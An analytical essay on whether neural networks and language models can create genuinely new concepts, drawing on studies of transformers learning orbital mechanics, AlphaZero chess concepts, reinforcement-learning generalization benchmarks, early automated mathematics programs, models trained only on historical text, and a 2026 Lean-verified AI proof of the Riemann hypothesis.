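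A likely reason is that training rewards a network only for what its predictions require. Vafa and colleagues also saw this in the board game Othello. When they had a network trained on lists of moves reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, which was all the network had needed to predict the next move. Predicting planets' positions doesn't require forces either, since Kepler did it with ellipses before Newton was born.

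Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to two design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. Neighboring intervals therefore started training no more alike than distant ones, and the network learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

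The other choice was how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal numbers with an R² of 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. With two positions the result reversed, and they could read the force with an R² of 0.999. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

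The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it could fit an ellipse instead, which also gave better long-range predictions.

So a transformer can represent force, but these researchers already knew to look for force, and they limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. For an undiscovered law, nobody would know which limit to impose or what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use force in a new task, and being able to read force from a network doesn't show that it would.

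Language models trained on physics books can state Newton's law, but they may not recognize when it applies. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Newer models have improved quickly at a related task. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of out-of-the-box scientific thinking, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 0.9 percent of first attempts and GPT-5.5 on 21.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 26.4 percent, and on 50 percent with five attempts.

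### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a machine

AlphaZero is not a language model, but it provides better evidence that a network can form concepts people lack. The DeepMind program combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it was not trained on human games.

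Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers at a step of the preferred line, and z⁻ for those at the same step of a worse line, they searched for a simple set of weights v such that

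v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v measures something that the preferred line has more of, though nobody has to know in advance what it is. (They also looked for things that the preferred line has less of.)

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or familiar. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate, then checked whether it played other positions of that kind better. To exclude familiar ones, they kept only candidates that fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

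Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

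In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the opposing king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players knew every part of this plan, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

The experiment was small, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters may also have improved partly because the lesson encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Their method produces a list of numbers and some examples, but no definition. They suggest a truly novel concept may need a new word.

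Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar gap in a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters. They could identify human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers. This shows that the deeper layers organize information differently, but not that they contain better concepts.

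AlphaZero's concepts are therefore evidence against the idea that neural networks can only recombine what people put into them. They don't show that a network can change the rules of a field, because the rules of chess were fixed and every game ended with a clear result.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Language models first learn to predict human text. Reinforcement learning is the part of their training most like AlphaZero's, and researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

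Researchers often measure a model's abilities with pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a model rarely uses. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models matched or beat them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths.

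Even if training only strengthens existing abilities, the effect can be large, because making each correct step more likely can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a case that looks more like a new ability. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots, and invented a programming notation for them that no model could have seen. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because no attempt earned a reward.

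The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, and then they rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family.

Studies of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills also disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems and carry each result into the next. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on chains of three to five parts if its earlier training had included two-part chains. Otherwise it had no effect, although the model could solve each part by itself. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces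 to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same text-editing functions as Yuan's team and found large improvements on longer combinations. One possible explanation is that ordinary training text already contains many examples of applying one function after another.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game in which a player might have to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). After reinforcement learning, a model could use more numbers than it had practiced with and build expressions with structures it had not seen. But it remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as 20 − (12 ÷ (1 + 3)).

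In several of the successes, someone had provided a stepping stone, such as partial credit or examples of short chains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provided stepping stones deliberately. It identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, had a teacher guide the model through them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. The model did better with both one attempt and 256 attempts, though the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher. Stepping stones are harder to provide for a new concept, because there is no obvious way to give credit for a partly formed one.

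### Testing three kinds of generalization

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into separate tests. They trained a model on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another that required a particular kind of change:

| Kind of generalization | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
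| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of a, b and c can form |

The model could solve the training problem in the last row by going through cases. For the test problem, it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of a, b and c and subtract the three that use only one letter. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, so there are 240 five-letter words.

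Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per test made a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters much better at harder problems of a familiar type. Its accuracy on harder examples of one kind of logic puzzle rose by 53 percentage points. The model improved much less at combining two skills, even when it had learned each one well. On the transformative problems, its accuracy often stayed at 0 percent. On one of these tests, which involved the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70 percent to 40 percent, apparently because training had entrenched the usual method.

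These results fit the view that models explore well and transform badly, but "transformative" has a weaker meaning here than it does for Boden. The model only had to switch to a method mathematicians already knew, without changing any rule or concept of mathematics. The model was also small and had just been deliberately trained on the wrong method.

DELTA, the successor to OMEGA, is the set of programming problems that includes the Manufactoria puzzles. Models trained on DELTA did well at combining skills, which models trained on OMEGA had mostly failed to do, but the transformative problems remained the hardest. One of these involved a ball whose starting position makes it bounce in an exactly repeating pattern. GPT-5 did best among the models not trained on DELTA, but its success rate at simulating several bouncing objects fell from about 80 percent on basic problems to about 10 percent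 on medium ones, and no model solved the hardest Manufactoria puzzles.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters did better on OMEGA when the worked solutions it first learned from were varied. After it had also practiced with reinforcement learning, it solved 45.4 percent of new problems that combined or transformed skills, given 64 attempts at each, compared with 39.4 percent when the worked solutions were similar. But it had practiced on other problems of these types, so the result doesn't show that it could solve them without such practice.

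The strongest models are now much more capable than those in the OMEGA study. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Routine methods often fail on olympiad problems, so models can probably switch methods much better than the OMEGA results suggested. However, an olympiad score doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of generalization, and every olympiad problem can be solved with existing concepts.

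### Where a new concept is kept

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a concept it forms during a task survives only in the context, in saved notes, or in the weights of a model later trained on it. Notes can preserve only concepts that the model has stated. A useful pattern that exists only in the network's activations disappears when the task ends.

Gwern and Asvin G. both see this as a serious obstacle, and the addition network shows why. Thousands of training steps changed how the network represented every number. A note explaining the circles would let a model follow the method, but would not change how it represents numbers in the first place. Similarly, a student with the definition of a group on a card can check whether something is a group, but may not notice groups in problems that never mention them. If deep conceptual change means noticing different things,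 a written definition gives only part of it.

Detkov and colleagues found that models often use information in the context better than information in their weights. A definition in the context is also available at every step. But models have difficulty building on many notes at once, since long chains of reasoning are hard for them even when every fact is in the prompt.

Programs that manage a model's context can ease this problem by splitting a task into parts and handling each part in a separate call to the model. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) found that a model that had learned to split up easier tasks could do the same with longer ones. Its benchmarks include a collection of about 456 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Claude's work on the zeta function also shows that an idea can last without any change to the weights, since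 a failed attempt led to the successful approach hours later. But that approach used existing concepts, so it doesn't show a model keeping a new concept and building on it.

Retraining can put a concept into a network's weights, and it can be quick if the examples are good. When Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to an earlier version of the program, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought that version to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Training on a definition alone may work less well, since models trained by Balesni and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues had trouble combining facts learned only in isolation unless they wrote out the steps. A new concept would probably need both a definition and many worked examples, which a model could write itself.

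Fixed weights therefore seem to delay a model's learning of new concepts rather than prevent it. People depend on written records too. Mathematicians learned Galois's theory from a text published years after his death and built on it, and a later model can learn from an earlier model's notes in much the same way. Researchers could measure how much a model loses in the meantime by giving one copy the definition of an unfamiliar concept, training another copy on examples of its use, and testing both on problems where the concept would help but is not mentioned.

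## Inventing a framework from scratch

The first people to use numbers, proofs and experiments had no text that explained them, while language models learn about all three from human writing. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI modeled on the brain, bases much of his case against language models on this difference.

### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes makes this argument most briefly in *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* Over thousands of years, billions of people created language, science and a huge economy "entirely from scratch". Billions of rocks could not have done this, and Byrnes thinks billions of today's language models couldn't either. He adds that a model can't invent language unless its training data already contain language.

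*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that a single brain design produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. That design also has to fit in the genome, whose 3 billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while a model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored much science in the genome, and people must have worked it out for themselves.

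Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but he expects it to take them no further than what people already know. He therefore believes that language models will never become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever", whatever data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software developers add, though he says he won't argue for this in that post. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate and had to work its way up to human level. He thinks a system that can reach human level by itself can keep improving.

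A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a similar point on a scale researchers could test. If you lock mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics and understanding it better, although nobody gave them new data. Language models can now do part of this. The Claude subagent that proved that half the zeta function's zeros are on the critical line had no internet access. But it proved a theorem rather than creating a concept, and its weights didn't change.

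Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which arose after new schools, starting in the late 1970s, brought together deaf children who had little access to any language. The children created one with its own grammar. Byrnes rightly says that a language model would not do the same if it started from random weights and got no grammatical language in its training data or prompt. But a network that learns by predicting text has nothing to learn from without text, whereas the children had each other, a shared world and things they wanted to say.

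Small neural networks have invented simple codes when researchers gave them something to communicate about. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained networks to control figures in a simulated space. A figure's goal could involve another figure, such as getting it to go to a certain landmark, and each figure could send symbols that initially had no meaning. The networks learned to use separate symbols for the action, the landmark and the figure they were addressing. Their code was far simpler than a human language, and they were not language models. But the experiment suggests that what a network is trained to do matters as much as whether it has seen any language.

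### What "from scratch" leaves in

Writing is a better example than language of something people invented from scratch. Arnon, Carmel and Fisher (2025) attribute the emergence of language to biological preparedness and cultural processes together, so even children who create a new grammar start with evolved abilities. The India Forum (2026) describes writing as an artifact that people invented perhaps three or four times. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and writing is roughly 5,000, so more than 98 percent of human history had passed before anyone wrote. Someone who studied people 20,000 years ago might have wrongly concluded that they could not invent mathematics. Similarly, a few years without a new framework from language models is weak evidence that they cannot invent one.

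No individual invented formal mathematics either. Mesopotamian scribes calculated areas and kept accounts because officials needed to measure land and collect taxes. Around 300 BC, Euclid organized the results of earlier Greek mathematicians, and Giuseppe Peano published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889. One of Masley's readers points out that negative numbers also developed gradually, and that their origins before the first Chinese texts to use them are unclear.

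"From scratch" could mean without any inherited culture. No individual has created mathematics that way, and a language model can't be tested that way, because it learns nearly everything it knows from text. Comparing humans with language models may still show that human brains learn in a more powerful way than networks that predict text. But it doesn't settle whether a model that has already learned from text can add a concept to what it knows.

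A fairer test would remove only the concept in question and whatever depends on it. Galois and Einstein could read earlier work, so a model should have access to the same work, up to the same date. It should also be able to request experiments and see the results. The test should compare communities with communities, so many agents should be able to share notes, and developers should be able to train later models on those notes, much as people teach students. The test should also account for effort. A thousand mathematicians working for 50 years put in 50,000 years of work, so a week of failed attempts by one model would be weak evidence that models can't create the concept.

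### Programs that built mathematics from a few concepts

In the 1970s, computer scientists began trying to build mathematics from a small set of basic concepts. Douglas Lenat's 1976 Stanford thesis described AM, a program that started with about 250 rules of thumb and 115 concepts, including sets, lists and equality but not numbers. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or changing its definition, and used its rules to rank them by how interesting they were. It repeatedly carried out the top task and added any new tasks that this suggested.

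AM arrived at numbers by changing a test for whether two lists are equal. The test compared the first items of the lists and then applied itself to the rest. Very few pairs of lists passed, so AM applied a rule for trying a looser test. AM dropped the comparison of first items, and any two lists of the same length then passed, such as (a, b, c) and (x, y, z). AM replaced every item with the same mark, so all lists of length three became the same list of three marks, which is a simple way to write the number 3.

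AM went on to define addition and multiplication, and then divisors, by running multiplication backward. One of its rules favored extreme cases, so it looked at numbers with very few divisors. Numbers with exactly two are the primes, and numbers with exactly three are the squares of primes, such as 4, 9 and 25. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It could not prove anything, and many of the roughly 200 concepts it created were useless. Eventually it stopped finding good ones. Its rules of thumb were about sets and lists and were little help in number theory, and it couldn't write new rules.

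People soon disputed how much of this AM had done itself. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's written account did not match the program closely enough for readers to tell which parts of it were responsible for its discoveries. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown published their own explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists and functions. Lisp is so close to the mathematics AM was exploring that a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful concept. For example, AM could get from equality to numbers by deleting one part of its equality test. If that test had been written in a computer's low-level machine code, a random change would probably have broken it.

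Lisp made numbers easy for AM to find, even though it contained no instruction to look for them. Mathematical language helps people and language models in a similar way. Generations of mathematicians chose its terms because they were useful, so a small change to a good definition is fairly likely to produce another sensible one. This makes new concepts easier to find near existing ones, but it may not help much with a framework that needs a very different language.

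Simon Colton's program HR, which he developed at Edinburgh in the late 1990s and named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, could both define concepts and get its conjectures proved. It started with a few concepts from number theory, or with the axioms of a kind of algebra such as group theory. Its cycle was:

1. HR applies one of about ten production rules to one or two existing concepts. One rule counts things, for example, and another negates a condition.
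2. It works out examples of the new concept.
3. If these match the examples of an existing concept, it conjectures that the two concepts are equivalent.
4. It sends conjectures in algebra to a theorem prover, and to another program that searches for counterexamples.
5. It scores its concepts for interest and builds on the best ones.

HR started from divisors, counted how many each number has, and then picked out the numbers divisible by that count. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6. Colton called these *refactorable numbers*. The first few are 1, 2, 8, 9 and 12. Every odd refactorable number is a square. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors divides n, so that number is odd too. The divisors of n come in pairs, k and n/k, so their number can be odd only if some k equals n/k, which makes n equal to k².

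Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already studied refactorable numbers in 1990, under the name tau numbers. HR had found them independently, so they were a new defined term for the program, though a minor one. HR also could not go beyond the production rules Colton had written.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a more recent system that replaces hand-written rules of thumb with a trained network. Minimo is a small transformer that starts with random weights and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It writes conjectures, tries to prove them with a guided search, and trains on the results. When a search fails, Minimo can still learn from the statements it reached along the way, because it has proofs of them. It also learns to write more conjectures that it can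 prove, but only with difficulty.

As training went on, Minimo's conjectures became harder, and it got better at proving human-written theorems it had never seen. This shows that a network can improve at mathematics without reading any human mathematics, which is some evidence against the idea that models are limited to what they can imitate. But Minimo proved more and more within a language its designers had fixed, without defining new concepts.

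In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues present FERMAT, an environment where a program can define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them, using actions similar to HR's. A language model writes and revises programs that score how interesting each concept is, in an evolutionary search like FunSearch's. Guided by these scores, the program found more of the standard concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields than it did with hand-written scores. Recovering standard concepts is a practical way to test a score, but it rewards the model for matching mathematicians' existing taste. It is harder to test whether the score would be high for a good concept that no mathematician has thought of.

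In all four systems, people chose the starting language and the ways of changing it. AM and HR still arrived at concepts that nobody had given them, which is evidence against the strict claim that machines can never create new concepts. It is weaker evidence about language models, because AM and HR were not language models, and Minimo, which resembles one, could only prove theorems.

### Familiar ideas without their names

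A quicker approach is to test whether current models can rediscover known ideas. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles that omit the field's terminology, then ask a model to reconstruct the technical solution. For example, a puzzle about mathematical groups could avoid the word "group", describe moves that can be combined and undone, and ask for a general account of them.

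This rules out the simplest shortcut, reciting a definition on seeing the term. But the concept is still in the model's weights. A model that has read thousands of pages about group theory may recognize the situation and translate what it knows into the puzzle's words. The puzzle writer has also chosen the question and removed irrelevant details, which was a large part of the original discovery. A good score on such puzzles is therefore better evidence that a model can tell when a concept applies than that it could have invented the concept. The first ability is still worth measuring, because models that can state Newton's law don't always recognize when they need it.

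### Models that have read only old books

To make sure that a model doesn't know a concept, researchers have to keep it out of the training text. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1900 is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text:

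| Model | Text ends | Parameters | A later idea it could be tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | Light comes in packets of energy (1905) |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | Special relativity (1905) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | General relativity (1915) |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Turing machines (1936) |

*GPT-1905* describes a model trained on text that covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM. The newest model of this kind, from *Lüshi-1840* (2026), was trained on Classical Chinese. Its developers intend it for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs, not scientific discovery.

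Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie, the largest of the four in the table, on 260 billion tokens of mostly English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter, photocopying and Turing's machine, but they report no results. Turing's machine would be a good test of Gangloff's claim that models can't choose what to formalize. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed Turing's problem in German in 1928, so it may not be in Talkie's training data.

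Michael Hla has gone furthest in testing such a model on physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900 that he trained with reinforcement learning to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics could not. The prompts present evidence about radioactive decay, the glow of hot objects and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

The photoelectric effect is an example of what the model has to work out. Brighter light frees more electrons from a metal but doesn't give each one more energy, and light below a certain frequency frees none. If light were only a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hν, where h is Planck's constant and ν is the light's frequency. An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts (a small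 unit of energy) to escape from sodium. A packet of blue light carries about 2.8, which is enough to free an electron, but a packet of red light carries about 1.8, so red light frees none however bright it is.

This version of GPT-1900 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version did better. Such a score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score of a modern model of the same size or of students who have not yet learned quantum theory. The pre-1900 model that could not get far with Einstein's elevator failed more clearly. None of these projects has yet reported a clear, unaided rediscovery of relativity or quantum theory.

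Even a success could be doubtful if later data leaked into the training set. The standard version of GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data", according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner replacement. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for the physics reasoning models, had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. That cutoff would allow texts containing Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy in units of hν, which is close to Einstein's answer.

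Old books are a common source of leaks, because a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still leaked into Talkie. TypewriterLM's developers looked for leaks by measuring how probable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under their model. The descriptions became less probable around the cutoff, as they should. This test can detect widespread leaks but could easily miss one footnote about relativity.

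Training after the text-prediction stage can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions. After this training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, although nobody had shown it any. If scores alone can teach a model a modern style, scores that favor modern physics can teach it to favor modern physics too.

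Prompts also add hindsight. Physicists in 1900 knew of many puzzling results, most of which did not lead to a new theory. If a prompt presents the photoelectric effect as a contradiction, the model doesn't have to work out which result to take seriously. The fairest prompt would include ordinary results, experimental mistakes and minor anomalies along with the important ones, and leave the model to identify what needs explaining.

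A failure is also hard to interpret, because these models are weak. GPT-1900's base model was trained on 22 billion tokens, about one seven-hundredth of the 15 trillion used for some modern open models, and Talkie was trained on about one fifty-eighth of that amount. Much of the text is also badly scanned. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human ones, although simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. More accurate modern transcription software tends to insert modern facts into the text.

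Talkie does poorly even on questions about its own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, its two versions scored 20.3 and 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie's base version did best when the benchmark instead measured which possible answer a model gave the highest probability, so it is good at recognizing how people wrote, but this is far short of being able to do physics.

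More old text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model with that level of ability could not have found the proofs of 2026 either. A model trained only on text from before 1931 could therefore fail to invent Turing's machine because it lacks general ability, and we would learn little about the best current models from that failure.

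### Deleting one concept

Removing a single concept from modern text would avoid this problem, because nearly all the text would remain. One of Masley's readers proposed doing this with his example of negative numbers. An AI company would use a strong model to find and remove every mention of negative numbers from its training data, train a model from scratch on the rest, and see whether that model could come up with the idea.

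The filtering would be difficult because negative numbers appear in winter temperatures, overdrawn bank accounts, electric charges, depths below sea level and much computer code. If 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token collection involved them, a filter that caught 99.99 percent of those 15 billion tokens would still leave 1.5 million, about as much text as 15 books. A stricter filter would also remove much of algebra and physics, and the model might then fail because it was bad at mathematics generally. Researchers could check for this by training a second model on text with the same amount of unrelated mathematics removed.

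The questions would need as much care as the filter. Asking for a number that makes x + 3 = 1 true already suggests that such a number could exist. A less revealing task would be to design the simplest accounting system for traders who sometimes owe more than they own. The model might just keep separate columns for money and debts, as many people did. To count as having invented negative numbers, it should treat a debt as a number and work out how such numbers behave. For example, if the usual rules of arithmetic still hold, then

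0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = −1 + (−1) × (−1)

so (−1) × (−1) must be 1. A model that derived this rule without having seen it would have done more than rename debts.

Byrnes proposes a related experiment in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Developers would train a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, the study of vectors and matrices, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer, even with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject. In his view, real understanding has to be in the weights. For each token it produces, the model has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of unfamiliar terms explained by other unfamiliar terms.

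A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, which its early layers could then use to build a richer representation of the concept. Reinforcement learning could teach it which explanations work. Byrnes answered that these notes would only make the textbook longer, and the model would still have to understand it from the beginning at every step. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail, but thought larger ones might succeed.

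Talkie offers a little evidence about this disagreement. Nobody had written a Python program by 1930, but Levine and colleagues put several example programs in its context and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example, so it did not show the layered understanding that Byrnes has in mind. But results on this test improved slowly and steadily as the models got larger.

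Byrnes wrote that nobody had done the linear algebra experiment. It would combine well with filtering negative numbers out of a model's training data, because researchers could give one copy of the filtered model only problems and another copy a textbook. If the copy with only problems invented a consistent system of negative numbers, the claim that language models never invent concepts would be false for that concept. If it failed but the other copy could use the textbook to solve new problems, the model could learn the concept but had not invented it. If both failed, researchers could train a third copy on the textbook to test whether the weights have to change, as Byrnes expects.

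## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about new concepts

The best current models have done their most impressive work in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with an unreleased version of Claude, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Many people had thought a proof would require new mathematics, and if they were right, this one should contain a new concept.

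### What the checks established

Alpöge published Lean code but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge chose not to release a prose version, which had passed 250,000 pages. The code ends in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state a generalized version for the functions that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

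Nobody had to read the code to find out whether it was right. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them the day after the release:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
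2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement, and not one with altered definitions?* Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
4. *Could it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

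The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the five theorems rest on 1,484,729 declarations and use only Lean's three standard axioms. So the proof contains no new rules, the last of the four grades of novelty. It could still contain a new kind of object, since groups needed no new axioms either.

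The checks don't explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't identify the few key steps. Counterexamples are easier to understand. To check Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a reader can calculate one determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. The reader then knows why the conjecture is false, even if it isn't clear how the map was found.

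### How the proof works, as far as anyone knows

An online atlas of the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), separates one hard estimate from two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums over the primes and their powers, of which the simplest is

G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x log x + (1 + γ)x

The sum runs over the prime powers n up to x (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and so on). Λ(n) is the logarithm of the prime that n is a power of, and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(x) stays within roughly 0.046√x of log 2π (about 1.84). For x = 10 the sum is 9.11, so G(10) is 9.11 − 23.03 + 15.77, or about 1.86. This differs from log 2π by about 0.02, which is within the bound of about 0.15 that follows from the hypothesis.

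Every zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. A zero on the critical line has real part ½, and its wave grows like √x. If there were a zero with real part 0.6, its wave would grow like x^0.6, which is a hundred times √x when x is 10²⁰. Alpöge and Claude proved that certain combinations of these sums stay below

x^(½ + 9ε)

for any small ε, throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) that start as late as one likes. With ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.59, so a wave growing like x^0.6 would eventually break the limit. The limit applies only from above, but waves have peaks, and the stretches are long enough to contain many of them. (The actual argument is more careful, because waves from different zeros can partly cancel.) So there are no zeros to the right of the line. Off the line, zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

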